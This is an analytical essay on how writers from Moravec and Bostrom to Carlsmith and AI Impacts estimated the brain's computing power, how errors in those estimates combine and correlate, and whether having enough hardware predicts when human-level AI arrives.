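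Leaving out the synapses is hard to justify for a simulation. A neuron combines signals from thousands of others before it fires, and in an artificial neural network each such connection requires at least a multiplication and an addition. Bradbury's number could still be right if most of this activity is redundant, so that a clever program could get the same result with one operation per firing. But he would need to argue for that, and he didn't in his message.

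### How often does a synapse carry a signal?

The firing rate should have been questioned more. Bostrom assumed that neurons fire 100 times a second, Kurzweil 200, Bradbury 10 to 100, and Merkle 10. Merkle could also check his figure against his calculation of how many signals the brain has the energy to send.

In an insulated nerve fibre, an impulse jumps between gaps in the insulation about a millimetre apart. At each jump a stretch of membrane discharges, like a small capacitor, and then recharges. Merkle put the capacitance at 9 × 10^−13 farads and the voltage at 0.11 volts. The energy in a capacitor is half the capacitance times the voltage squared, so each jump uses about 5 × 10^−15 joules. The brain runs on about 25 watts, and he assumed that 10 of those go to useful computation. Ten watts can power at most 2 × 10^15 jumps a second.

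Merkle converted the number of jumps into a number of synaptic signals using the speed of human vision. People can recognise an image in about a tenth of a second, which leaves time for at most 100 synapses in a row, at a millisecond each. The signal travels perhaps 100 millimetres in that time, or one synapse per millimetre, so the brain can send about 2 × 10^15 synaptic signals a second. He thought this upper bound was unlikely to be wrong by more than a factor of ten.

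Bostrom's estimate assumes that neurons send 5 × 10^16 signals a second, 25 times as many as Merkle's energy budget allows. Kurzweil's assumes ten times as many as the budget allows. Divided among Bostrom's 5 × 10^14 synapses, the budget allows each one about four signals a second, instead of the 100 he assumes. Carlsmith uses about one. At four a second, Bostrom's calculation gives 10^16 instead of 2.5 × 10^17. But the energy budget limits only the number of signals, so someone who thinks each signal is equivalent to a thousand operations can still defend a large total.

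### How much detail does a simulation need?

Most of the thousandfold gap between Moravec's and Bostrom's estimates comes from a disagreement about what a program has to copy. If 100 million MIPS can do the work of 10^11 neurons, each neuron gets 1,000 instructions a second. Moravec admitted that this was probably too little to simulate a real neuron, which can produce 1,000 precisely timed pulses a second. He had in mind very efficient programs that reproduce what a group of about a thousand neurons does together, without simulating individual neurons. He objected to counting the switching inside the group, writing in his reply to Sandberg that "it is the final computation that matters, not the fuss in doing it".

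He has a point, because simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator takes far more computation than adding two numbers requires. But only someone who knows that the transistors are adding can skip the simulation. People knew roughly what the retina was computing, but they didn't know this for most of the cortex. Bostrom expected programmers to eventually replace thousand-neuron modules with something that needed less computation. He noted that unless they could work out how to do that without first building a whole brain, the reduction would come only after human-level AI already existed.

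Anyone who cites Moravec to show that existing hardware is powerful enough is therefore also assuming that efficient programs can be written for the parts of the brain that nobody yet knows how to imitate.

There is also no natural upper limit, because a neuroscientist can use any amount of computation on a single neuron by modelling more of its chemistry. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil kept 10^16 as his estimate for a "functional simulation" of all the brain's regions. He estimated 10^19 for simulating the important irregularities in every neuron and connection, which would take another 1,000 calculations per signal. In 2001 he had reached a figure close to 10^16 by counting connections, so a reader who sees only the number can't tell which kind of simulation it is for.

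Bostrom added a postscript the same year about Blue Brain, a Swiss project with IBM to simulate 10,000 cortical neurons in close detail on a computer of 2.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s. He wrote that simulating a whole brain at that level would need about 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. Scaling up to the 10^11 neurons in his earlier calculation gives 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s, so he either counted only about a tenth of the brain's neurons or made a tenfold arithmetic error.

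Three years later he and Sandberg published a roadmap for whole brain emulation, which means copying a particular brain into software. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists their estimates for the levels of detail that participants in their workshop found most plausible. A network of simplified firing neurons needs 10^18 FLOP/s, a simulation of the cells' electrical behaviour needs 10^22, and one that includes their chemistry needs 10^25. These estimates are for a faithful copy. An AI might match a person's abilities with almost none of the chemistry, and Bostrom thought in 1998 that simple standardised units would probably be enough, though nobody has shown how simple they can be.

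Neuroscience since then hasn't settled the estimate. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) still calls the hardware requirements "radically uncertain" and repeats the roadmap's range of 10^15 to 10^30. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) adopts 10^16 as a convenient unit because the amount of computation a brain does "has no canonical answer", and gives the range in the literature as 10^15 to 10^17.

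### How far one estimator moved

Yudkowsky lowered his estimate from 10^17 in July 1999 to 10^15 FLOP/s by April 2000, according to a message to the Extropians that Bradbury quoted in a reply. Yudkowsky also wanted each processor to perform at least 10^9 operations per second, and preferably 10^12, which ruled out using a huge number of slower ones. Bradbury asked whether better understanding would reduce the requirement further, as it seemed to have done for speech recognition. He also suspected that the real measure of a brain was how much information passes between its neurons, which a count of operations leaves out.

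A year later, on the SL4 mailing list, Yudkowsky (2001), in *Human-level software crossover date*, worked through the anatomy of the cortex. Using the *MIT Encyclopedia of the Cognitive Sciences*, he took 2 × 10^10 neurons and grouped them into minicolumns, vertical bundles of about 100 neurons each. That gives 200 million minicolumns. He guessed that each one does the work of a single call to a small procedure, 20 instructions long, and that all of them run once every hundredth of a second:

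(2 × 10^8) minicolumns × 20 instructions × 100 times a second = 4 × 10^11 instructions per second.

Yudkowsky gave the factors and left the multiplication to the reader. The product is 250,000 times smaller than his figure of 21 months before.

Yudkowsky's estimate is lower almost entirely because he allowed only 20 instructions to simulate a minicolumn for a hundredth of a second. By the encyclopedia's count of 10^14 synapses in the cortex, a minicolumn has about 500,000 synapses. At Bostrom's rate of 100 signals a second per synapse, they would carry about 500,000 signals in a hundredth of a second. Yudkowsky's figure works out to 20 instructions a second per neuron, compared with Moravec's 1,000, and he offered no evidence that so few would be enough. He also left out the cerebellum and everything else below the cortex, hoping that the cortex was a large enough part of the brain for this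 not to matter.

Holding him to 4 × 10^11 would be unfair, because he did not believe in the comparison. He began the message by saying brains and computers have such different architectures that "analogies between hardware are not of much use". He suspected that the brain stores and looks up so much in parallel only because its slow neurons have to finish everything in a few steps, a limit that a fast processor doesn't have. Near the end he wrote that the software an AI needs is not even vaguely analogous to the brain's. He was interested in the exercise mainly as a way to guess how many separate pieces of software a mind contains.

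This reflects fairly well on Hughes. Yudkowsky's figures changed because he reasoned from his own design in 1999 and from cortical anatomy in 2001. Nobody had built an AI in between that could have taught him what one requires. When a change in reasoning can move an estimate by a factor of 250,000, a listener needs to see the reasoning.

### How errors combine

Each of these estimates multiplies its inputs together, so errors are easiest to track on a logarithmic scale, where multiplication becomes addition. An input that could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction has an uncertainty of 1 order of magnitude. A factor of three is about 0.5 orders of magnitude, and a factor of 1.25 is about 0.1.

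Suppose that in a calculation like Bostrom's the number of neurons may be wrong by a factor of 1.25, the synapses per neuron by 3, the firing rate by 10, and the operations per signal by 10. If all four are wrong in the same direction, the uncertainties simply add: 0.1 + 0.5 + 1 + 1 = 2.6 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 400. If the errors are independent, some will usually cancel, and the typical error is the square root of the sum of the squares:

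√(0.1² + 0.5² + 1² + 1²) ≈ 1.5 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 32.

The largest sources of error account for nearly all of the total uncertainty. A perfect count of the brain's neurons would still leave the total at 1.5 orders of magnitude, so quoting the latest neuron count to two decimal places barely improves the estimate. Narrowing the firing rate to within a factor of two would reduce the total to about 1.2 orders of magnitude, a factor of 15.

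The square-root rule understates the total error when the individual errors are in the same direction. Bostrom himself said that his inputs looked too high rather than too low. If four inputs are each three times too high, their product is 81 times too high, even though none of them would look outrageous alone.

Some estimates also depend on the square of an input, which magnifies any rounding error. Sandberg offered Moravec an estimate based on columns of about 100 neurons. The 30 billion cells of the cortex make 3 × 10^8 columns, which he rounded to 10^8. He assumed that each column connects to 1 percent of the others, so the number of connections grows with the square of the number of columns. With 10^8 columns there are 10^14 connections, which at 100 signals a second gives 10^16 operations per second. Without the rounding, he would have got 9 × 10^16, nine times as much.

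### When a tenfold error matters

Kurzweil and Bostrom both knew their estimates were rough, but they were forecasting a date. While computers keep doubling in power, even a large error shifts that date by only a few years. If power doubles every 18 months, a tenfold error in the estimate of the brain's requirements moves the date by about five years. Bostrom wrote that raising his estimate tenfold would "merely add three to five years", depending on the doubling time. Even Yudkowsky's factor of 250,000 is only 18 doublings, or 27 years at 18 months each.

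That reassurance does not help someone who claims that the hardware already exists, because an existing computer has a fixed speed. If the brain needs ten times more computing power than they estimated, and the computer exceeded their estimate by less than a factor of ten, then it does not match a brain, however fast next year's computers are. A program that needs less computing power than the brain might still run on it, but the brain estimate is not evidence of that.

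The estimates look very different when compared with two real machines cited in Bostrom's paper and its postscripts. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 ran at 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second, and IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14 by October 2005.

| Estimate | Multiplication | Operations per second | Fastest computer of 1997 | Blue Gene/L, 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradbury, 1999, neocortex only | 2 × 10^10 neurons × 10 to 100 firings | 2 × 10^11 to 2 × 10^12 | Enough, except near the top of the range | Enough |
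| Yudkowsky, 2001, multiplied out | 2 × 10^8 minicolumns × 20 × 100 | 4 × 10^11 | Enough | Enough |
| Moravec's retina, scaled by neurons | 10^9 × 1,000 | 10^12 | Just enough | Enough |
| Moravec, 1998, scaled by volume | 10^9 × 100,000 | 10^14 | 67 times too slow | Enough |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 10^11 × 10^3 × 200 | 2 × 10^16 | 13,000 times too slow | 77 times too slow |
| Bostrom, 1998, upper figure | 10^11 × 5,000 × 100 × 5 | 10^17 | 67,000 times too slow | About 400 times too slow |
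| Yudkowsky, 1999 | None given | 10^17 | 67,000 times too slow | About 400 times too slow |

Bostrom correctly reported in his 2005 postscript that Blue Gene/L had passed Moravec's estimate. The margin was a factor of 2.6. Moravec's choice between neurons and volume changed his estimate by a factor of 100, and his choice of ten images a second, where Merkle used 100, changed it by another factor of ten. If the typical error is a factor of 32, as in the example above, a computer has to beat the central estimate by about that much before we can be fairly confident that it is fast enough. For Moravec's estimate, that means 3 × 10^15 operations per second, twelve times what Blue Gene/L could do.

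## When do separate estimates confirm one another?

An uncertain estimate becomes more believable if someone reaches the same figure by a different method. Moravec thought he had confirmed his retina-based figure of 100 million MIPS in two ways, by comparing it with the computer that beat the world chess champion and with the brain's memory capacity.

Agreement between two estimates is weak evidence unless the second could have been wrong independently of the first. The second estimate needs different inputs, because two people who use the same synapse count will share any error in it. It also needs a different method, because everyone who scales up by volume counts white matter as computing tissue. Finally, it must have been possible for the results to differ. A match proves nothing if the person doing the check can adjust a number until the answer fits.

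### Kasparov at one-thirtieth efficiency

Deep Blue examined 200 million chess positions a second. Moravec reckoned that chess programs on ordinary computers spend about 16,000 instructions on each position, so Deep Blue was doing the work of a machine with

200 million × 16,000 = 3.2 × 10^12 instructions per second, or about 3 million MIPS.

Deep Blue had about a thirtieth of the computing power Moravec estimated for the brain, yet it and Kasparov played about equally well. Moravec argued that people use their brains inefficiently on a problem as strange as chess. He thought it "plausible" that Kasparov, though hardly anyone else, managed an efficiency of one thirtieth, and he concluded that the match supported his retina-based estimate.

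The chess comparison uses different inputs and a different method from the retina calculation, but nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency. Moravec got the figure of one thirtieth by dividing Deep Blue's speed by the brain estimate he was checking, and then judged that the answer sounded reasonable. Anyone can do the same with another brain estimate and get a different efficiency.

| Brain estimate | Operations per second | Efficiency Kasparov would need |
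|---|---|---|
| Retina scaled by neurons | 10^12 | 300 percent |
| Moravec's 1988 figure | 10^13 | About 1/3 |
| Moravec's 1998 figure | 10^14 | About 1/30 |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2 × 10^16 | About 1/7,000 |
| Bostrom's upper figure | 10^17 | About 1/33,000 |

One third is at least as believable as one thirtieth for the best player in history, so the check would have seemed to support Moravec's older figure too. Moravec himself gives a reason to accept even an efficiency as low as one in 7,000. He put people's ability to do general-purpose calculation at under a millionth of a MIPS, which for a brain of 100 million MIPS is an efficiency of less than one in 10^14. Carlsmith similarly points out that multiplying two 32-bit numbers in your head takes a great many nerve signals, while a computer does it in one FLOP. He doubts that the effort a brain puts into chess is any simple function of the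 computation chess requires.

Deep Blue would have counted against Moravec's estimate if it had needed more than 100 million MIPS to match Kasparov, because Kasparov's efficiency would then have come out above 100 percent. Even then, Moravec could reasonably have blamed the chess program, since chess programs were wasteful. For the same reason, the 300 percent in the table doesn't rule out a brain estimate of 10^12.

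A much weaker machine that matched Kasparov should also have counted against Moravec's estimate, and one has since been found. Stockfish reaches Deep Blue's strength on a 486, which ran at some tens of MIPS. Repeating Moravec's division with that machine lowers Kasparov's efficiency to one in a few million, though nothing about his brain has changed. The original figure of one thirtieth depended on how people wrote chess programs in 1997. The comparison would have been a real test if Moravec had first measured how efficiently people do other unnatural tasks and committed to a range before looking at Deep Blue. As it stands, it adds almost nothing to the retina estimate.

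### The memory check

Moravec's other check is better. He assumed that each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses stores about a byte, which makes 100 million megabytes. By his rule of one megabyte per MIPS, a brain with that much memory should run at 100 million MIPS, which is exactly the figure he got from the retina.

The two estimates could have disagreed, because the retina calculation doesn't use the synapse count and he took the rule relating memory to speed from the history of computers. But the rule is loose. By his account, the original Macintosh had an eighth of a megabyte of memory and ran at half a MIPS, while the last machine of that speed in the line had four megabytes, 32 times as much. Applying those two ratios to the brain's memory, as estimated from the synapse count, gives anything from 12.5 million to 400 million MIPS.

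The rule also did not hold for later chips. Carlsmith lists the V100, an Nvidia chip widely used for AI, at 10^14 FLOP/s with 3 × 10^10 bytes of memory on the chip. Holding Moravec's 10^14 bytes would take about 3,300 V100s, which together would perform 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Repeating the memory check with these chips would have given an answer some 3,000 times higher than Moravec's, and that answer would not have agreed with the estimate from the retina.

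### Carlsmith's four methods

Carlsmith made the most thorough attempt to compare methods. He consulted more than 30 experts and looked at four ways of estimating how much computation would be enough to match the brain.

Carlsmith gives most weight to the mechanistic method. He assumes 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each carrying 0.1 to 1 signals a second, for a total of 10^13 to 10^15 signals a second. Allowing 1 to 100 FLOP per signal gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He budgets separately for computing when each neuron fires. A simple model by Izhikevich needs 13 FLOP per neuron per millisecond, or about 10^15 FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which describes the currents through a neuron's membrane, needs about 10^17 FLOP/s, which Carlsmith thinks is more than necessary. He expects learning to fit into the same range, though he is less sure of this. He doesn't expect glia, the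 brain's other cells, to change the estimate much, because they are only about as numerous as neurons.

A much higher figure is possible. Beniaguev and colleagues trained an artificial neural network to imitate a detailed simulation of a single cortical neuron. The network was so large that running 10^11 copies would take 10^21 FLOP/s. Carlsmith gives this figure little weight because a smaller network might do as well.

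For the functional method, he returned to the retina. The brain is equivalent to between 10^3 and 10^6 retinas, depending on whether you scale by mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy, so Moravec's estimate of 10^9 calculations per second for one retina becomes 10^12 to 10^15 for the brain. But recent neural networks that predict the signals leaving the retina would need 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for one retina, which scales to 10^16 to 10^20. The two ranges don't overlap, even though both start from the retina, partly because the networks predict a nerve cell's exact pulses, while Moravec's estimate was for finding edges.

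Carlsmith also made an estimate based on the visual cortex. An image classifier called EfficientNet-B2 uses 10^9 FLOP per image, and people recognise about ten images a second, so matching that rate takes 10^10 FLOP/s. To extend this to the whole brain, Carlsmith had to guess how much of the visual cortex does the same job as the classifier, and how much bigger the classifier would have to be to match human vision. His guesses lead to totals between 10^13 and 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. They are as adjustable as Kasparov's one thirtieth, but Carlsmith admits this, calling them "very made-up" and comparing the exercise to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates.

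The limit method relies on Landauer's principle, under which erasing a bit of information releases at least about 3 × 10^−21 joules of heat at body temperature. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most 7 × 10^21 bits a second. If one FLOP is enough to replace each erased bit, matching the brain takes at most 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. An ordinary FLOP on 8-bit numbers erases at least eight bits, which lowers the limit to about 10^21 FLOP/s. The multiplier circuits in present computers erase about 500 bits per FLOP, which lowers it to 10^19 FLOP/s.

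The weak step in this argument is the assumption that the brain must erase bits for each FLOP it performs. In theory a machine can compute while erasing hardly any bits, and the brain may do nothing that resembles a FLOP. Carlsmith gives more weight to how much energy the brain wastes. A typical pulse from a cortical neuron gives off at least ten billion times the minimum heat for erasing one bit, so it would be surprising if the brain were computing near the physical limit.

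The communication method estimates how much computing the brain does from how fast information moves around it. Paul Christiano, an adviser on the project, estimated that a V100 chip moves data about ten times as fast as a brain over short distances and 300 times as fast over long ones. If evolution and chip designers strike a similar balance between moving data and computing with it, the brain does no more computing than a V100. But the brain has thousands of times as much memory as the chip, so a comparison based on memory suggests that the brain does more. Carlsmith had not vetted these figures and put little weight on them.

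| Method | Starting point | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Synapses, signals and neuron models | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Functional | Moravec's retina | 10^12 to 10^15 |
| Functional | Neural networks that predict the retina's signals | 10^16 to 10^20 |
| Functional | Image classifier and visual cortex | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Limit | Energy and Landauer's principle | At most 10^19 to 7 × 10^21 |
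| Communication | Comparison with a V100 | At most 10^14 |
| Communication | Signals between neurons (TEPS) | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |

Overall, Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to do what a brain does, given the right software, and less than 10 percent likely that the job requires more than 10^21. He gives finer probabilities for one kind of program, a model with a working counterpart for every neuron and synapse:

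| FLOP/s needed for such a model | Probability |
|---|---|
| Under 10^13 | 15 percent |
| 10^13 to 10^15 | 30 percent |
| 10^15 to 10^17 | 30 percent |
| 10^17 to 10^21 | 20 percent |
| Over 10^21 | 5 percent |

Probabilities assigned to ranges are more useful than a single number for judging a hardware claim. If you spread each probability evenly over its range on a logarithmic scale, Blue Gene/L in 2005 had a little over a one in three chance of being fast enough for a model of this kind, and the fastest supercomputer of 1997 had less than a 15 percent chance.

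Several of the methods can be wrong for the same reason. None of them estimates the minimum computing power needed, so they are all too high if clever programs can be far more efficient than the brain. The mechanistic and functional methods are both less reliable because neuroscientists don't know what most circuits in the brain are for. In his summary of the project, Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, Carlsmith adds that nobody can reliably measure how a neuron turns its inputs into outputs in a behaving animal. He also drew on the same pool of experts throughout, and suspected that they leaned towards low estimates of the computing power required.

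The limit method mostly avoids this problem. Carlsmith counts it as independent evidence because many of the arguments for it would hold even if the other methods were wrong about how neurons compute. It could also have contradicted the mechanistic estimates, since a ceiling of 10^12 would have been strong evidence against their range. But a ceiling of 10^21 is too high to show whether the answer is 10^14 or 10^17, and nearly every hardware claim of the period depends on that difference.

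### Counting messages instead of operations

In 2015 the research group AI Impacts tried to avoid the question of how many operations a nerve signal is worth. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* measures the brain in traversed edges per second. TEPS is a benchmark for supercomputers, which have to search a huge random network and get a score for how many of its links they follow each second. In the brain, the neurons are the points of the network, the synapses are the links, and a signal crossing a synapse follows a link:

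(1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14) synapses × 0.1 to 2 signals a second = 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS.

The best computer on the benchmark at the time, Sequoia at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, scored 2.3 × 10^13, just above the bottom of that range.

AI Impacts called this estimate of the brain's communication a "relatively independent complement" to estimates based on computation. Pulses along nerve fibres carry most of the brain's long-distance messages, and it is fairly easy to work out how much information they contain without knowing what the brain computes with them. The estimate still leaves out communication inside neurons and treats one signal as equivalent to following one link in the benchmark's network. It also assumes the brain's network is similar enough to the benchmark's to compare them, although a neuron has thousands of connections and a point in the benchmark has about 32.

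The two estimates are only relatively independent. AI Impacts' method leaves out the most disputed factor, the number of operations per signal, but like the mechanistic method, it multiplies the number of synapses by the firing rate. If neurons fire ten times as often as AI Impacts assumed, both estimates are ten times too low.

Converting the brain's estimated TEPS to FLOP/s also reintroduces the disputed factor, the number of operations per signal. AI Impacts found that eight top supercomputers had a fairly steady ratio of 500 to 600 FLOP/s per TEPS. Multiplying the brain's TEPS by that ratio gives 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. This is in effect a mechanistic estimate with about 550 operations per signal, where Carlsmith allowed 1 to 100. The 550 comes from the way engineers build supercomputers.

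TEPS is more useful as a separate requirement than as a cross-check on FLOP/s estimates. At the same ratio of TEPS to FLOP/s, a supercomputer with Moravec's 10^14 operations per second would reach only about 2 × 10^11 TEPS, a hundredth of the lowest estimate for the brain. Someone who claims that such a machine is powerful enough has to explain how it would move messages fast enough.

### What shared errors do to an average

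There is a formula for how much several estimates help. Suppose n estimates each have a typical error of σ orders of magnitude, and each pair of errors has correlation r. If r is 0, one estimate's error tells you nothing about another's, and if r is 1 they are all wrong by the same amount. When you average the estimates on a logarithmic scale, the typical error of the average is

σ × √((1 + (n − 1) × r) / n).

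Take four estimates, each uncertain by 1.5 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 32. If their errors are independent, the average is uncertain by

1.5 × √(1/4) = 0.75 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 6.

If the errors have a correlation of 0.7, it is

1.5 × √(3.1/4) ≈ 1.3 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 20.

If each estimate has a standard deviation of 1.5 orders of magnitude and the errors of any two have a correlation of 0.7, four estimates are about as informative as 1.3 independent ones. Collecting more of the same kind hardly helps. Averaging reduces only the errors that differ between estimates, so the standard deviation of the average never falls below 1.5 × √0.7 orders of magnitude, which is a factor of about 18.

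You can roughly estimate r from the inputs. In the earlier example with four inputs, the squares of the errors add up to 2.26, of which the operations per signal contribute 1. Suppose a second estimate shares every input except the operations per signal, as the TEPS conversion roughly does, and replaces that input with an equally uncertain conversion factor. The shared inputs then account for 1.26 of the 2.26, so r is about 0.56. Averaging the two estimates reduces the uncertainty from 1.5 orders of magnitude to 1.3, whereas averaging two independent estimates would reduce it to 1.1.

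Correlated estimates look more convincing than independent ones because they land closer together. If each estimate has a typical error of 1.5 orders of magnitude, two independent estimates typically differ by a factor of more than 100, while two whose errors have a correlation of 0.7 typically differ by a factor of about 15, whether or not either is close to the truth.

### Different figures for different things

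On Hall's scale, Kurzweil's brain figure is about 300 times Moravec's. Hall attributed the gap to Moravec's efficient programs, which wouldn't have to simulate neurons as Kurzweil's would. That explanation is sensible, but it means the two figures can't confirm each other, because they estimate the computation needed by different kinds of program. The only evidence that efficient programs need 300 times less computation is the gap itself. The same explanation would have fit Kurzweil's 10^19 for a more detailed simulation, which is some 300,000 times Moravec's figure. A better test is to compare both kinds of program on the same piece of the brain, and the retina comes close to allowing this. Moravec's edge detection needs 10^9 operations per second, while the networks that predict the retina's signals need 10^13 to 10^14, or 10,000 to 100,000 times as many. Carlsmith suspects that those networks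 are much larger than necessary, so the comparison doesn't refute Hall, but it doesn't support a factor of 300 either.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts wanted "a few relatively independent estimates" of what the brain needs (Grace 2015), but she ran into the same difficulty when she converted the main estimates into prices. At the hardware prices of the day, running a brain would have cost about $3 an hour by Moravec's estimate and $1,000 by Kurzweil's. The three levels of detail in Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap came to $100,000, $1 billion and $1 trillion an hour. The average of the five prices on a logarithmic scale is about $800,000 an hour, which doesn't correspond to any system that had been proposed. The prices are useful only once a buyer has decided which kind of program is needed.

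Estimates can also give the same number without confirming one another. In a 2015 blog post, Tim Dettmers argued that running the brain's algorithms takes at least 10^21 FLOP/s. Carlsmith's ceiling for 8-bit arithmetic is also about 10^21, and so is the figure from Beniaguev's network. These don't count as three confirmations of 10^21, because Dettmers's figure is a minimum and the ceiling is a maximum. If both were right, the brain would be computing about as efficiently as physics allows for 8-bit arithmetic, which is very hard to believe given the heat it gives off. *Comments on the singularity is nowhere near* disputes Dettmers's estimate. In a note of December 2025, its author withdrew many details of the opening section but said of the main argument, which concerns where the 10^21 comes from, that they were "more confident in it than ever".

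Restating an old figure, as *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* did with 10^16, doesn't add a vote either.

### The Uncertain Future

The Uncertain Future, a web tool from about 2009, was meant to handle rival estimates more carefully. Visitors entered probability distributions for when various things would happen, including the arrival of human-level AI that doesn't copy the brain in detail. The tool listed published claims beside that question, most with a button that loaded the makers' interpretation of the author's distribution. Visitors could therefore see differences in confidence. McCarthy, who thought AI might take five years or five hundred, got a spread four times as wide as Moravec's.

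But the entries on the list were not all independent, though a visitor could easily think they were. Moravec's 1988 book and 1998 article both scale up the retina, and Bostrom's 1998 paper takes Moravec's figure as its lower estimate. Anyone who settled on a date in the middle of those three was counting the same retina three times. The entry for Moravec's 1998 article also listed extrapolations from both the retina and Deep Blue as the basis for its brain figure, but getting a brain figure from Deep Blue requires a guess about how efficiently Kasparov thinks.

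## Does enough hardware tell you when human-level AI will arrive?

Dan Clemmensen, a systems architect, commented on Moravec's 1998 paper alongside the economist Robin Hanson. He guessed that a $20 reprogrammable chip could do the work of one of Deep Blue's 256 chess chips, so less than $6,000 of parts would give a good desktop computer Deep Blue's power for other tasks too. If so, he wrote, the hardware for human-level AI was "available today" and the rest was "merely" a small matter of programming. Deep Blue had only a thirtieth of the power Moravec thought a brain needed, so even the hardware would have cost nearer $180,000. But the programming is the larger problem, and it needs a probability of its own:

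chance of AI within ten years = chance that the hardware is enough × chance that someone then finds the program within ten years.

If you are 90 percent sure that the hardware is powerful enough, and think there is a 10 percent chance that someone will write the necessary program within ten years, then the chance of human-level AI in that time is 9 percent. Better estimates of the brain's computing power that made you 99 percent sure of the hardware would raise this only to 9.9 percent, while evidence that tripled the chance of the program being written would raise it to 27 percent. Computers also improve during the ten years, which pushes the chance of having powerful enough hardware towards 100 percent whatever today's machines can do.

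Confidence that old hardware was enough can even count against an early date for human-level AI. If McCarthy, who offered no date himself, was right in 2007 that the computers of 1977 were fast enough, researchers had been failing for thirty years on adequate machines. Under a rule from the mathematician Laplace, the chance of a first success in the next m years, after n years of failure, is m / (n + m + 1). After thirty years of failure, the chance of success in the next ten is 10/41, or 24 percent. If the hardware had become adequate only five years before 2007, the chance would be 10/16, or 63 percent. These figures are crude because the rule treats every year alike and ignores everything else you know, but a long run of failures on adequate hardware suggests that the program is hard to write.

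### Moravec's case that programs follow hardware

Moravec thought the failures happened because the machines had been far too weak. From 1960 to 1990, the power of computers in general grew a hundred thousandfold, but AI programs went on running at about 1 MIPS. Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, blamed shrinking budgets. As computing got cheaper, AI researchers spent correspondingly less on it, going from $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s to $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers by the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations later that decade.

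Around 1990 the budgets stopped falling, and the computing power available to one program began to double every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998. During those years programs began to read print, transcribe speech and steer vehicles across the country. Another program took five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer to prove the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for sixty years.

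Moravec also argued that speed makes up for missing knowledge. Programs that read printed text became good when ordinary computers reached 10 MIPS, and they relied on hand-built detectors for parts of letters. Past 100 MIPS, programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples, and the newest ones learned everything that way. This argument is the best reason to infer dates from hardware, because it means faster computers also make the necessary program easier to find.

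Hanson doubted that the examples were typical. He said many AI researchers had avoided chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition because they thought computing power was the limit in those fields. They had instead chosen problems they thought were limited by how much a program knew, and progress on those might not follow hardware at all. Moravec answered that these researchers had made a "giant mistake", since most human intuition is unconscious and needs enormous computing power as well as enormous knowledge. When Hanson asked whether collecting that knowledge would also keep pace with hardware, Moravec replied more generally that computing power was the "pacing factor" under current circumstances.

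Hanson also asked whether, on this theory, one should fire most researchers and give the rest supercomputers. Moravec answered with a small model in which a thousand researchers each have a 100-MIPS workstation, the price of computing halves every year, and full AI needs 100 million MIPS. AI then arrives in year 20. If only ten researchers remain and share all the computing money, each has 100 times the power, and they could finish in year 14. Moravec didn't believe they would, because ten people can't do enough trial and error.

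In Moravec's model, AI arrives when computers reach 100 million MIPS, however much work the software takes, so the model can only return the hardware date he put in. Hanson told him it was missing the number of trials needed, the cost of each trial, and how the number of trials depends on the number of researchers. Neither Moravec nor anyone else had those figures.

Even if AI does improve in step with hardware, the trend doesn't show how much computing power human-level AI needs. From thirty years of computer vision work, Moravec thought that a program needs about 1 MIPS to follow a white line, 100 to follow a road and 10,000 to find objects in clutter. To extend this scale to human level, he had to rely on his retina estimate, which assumes a particular kind of program. In *Ripples and Puddles* (April 2000), he acknowledged that a much more abstract program might run on existing computers,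 though devising it might take world-class geniuses lifetimes of work.

### Kurzweil's separate argument about software

Kurzweil agreed that hardware is "necessary but not sufficient" for human-level AI. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, he estimated that software developers' productivity doubles about every six years, while the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every year. At those rates, over thirty years productivity would grow by a factor of 32 and computing power per dollar by a factor of about a billion. If programmers had to work out human intelligence for themselves, a date predicted from hardware alone could be much too early.

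Kurzweil expected researchers to copy the software from the brain, and called it conservative to expect detailed models of all the brain's several hundred regions within thirty years. His main example was Lloyd Watts, who had modelled more than a dozen regions involved in hearing and used them to help a speech recogniser pick out one voice against background noise. That is a small start, and the thirty-year estimate depends on brain scanning and modelling continuing to improve exponentially. Still, Kurzweil argued for the software separately and gave it its own timetable, so a reader can doubt that forecast and still accept his hardware figures.

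### Yudkowsky's three factors

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) argues with imaginary versions of Moravec and other forecasters. He rejects using the brain to predict when AI will arrive, and counts his own 1999 forecast among the failed attempts. He says the arrival date depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can extrapolate available computing power from a graph, but they have no graph for the other two, and not knowing either one makes the predicted date unreliable.

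Having enough hardware is a poor guide to when human-level AI will arrive. Suppose, for illustration, that a computer already performs the 10^14 operations per second that Moravec thought a brain needs, and that hardware improves tenfold every five years. The wait would still depend on what people could do with their present knowledge and how fast they learn.

| Power needed with today's knowledge | Wait if methods never improve | Wait if better methods also save a factor of ten every five years |
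|---|---|---|
| 10^14 operations per second | None | None |
| 10^20 | 30 years | 15 years |
| 10^26 | 60 years | 30 years |

Every row uses the same estimate of how much computing power the brain's evolved design needs. Only the first row assumes that people can match that design.

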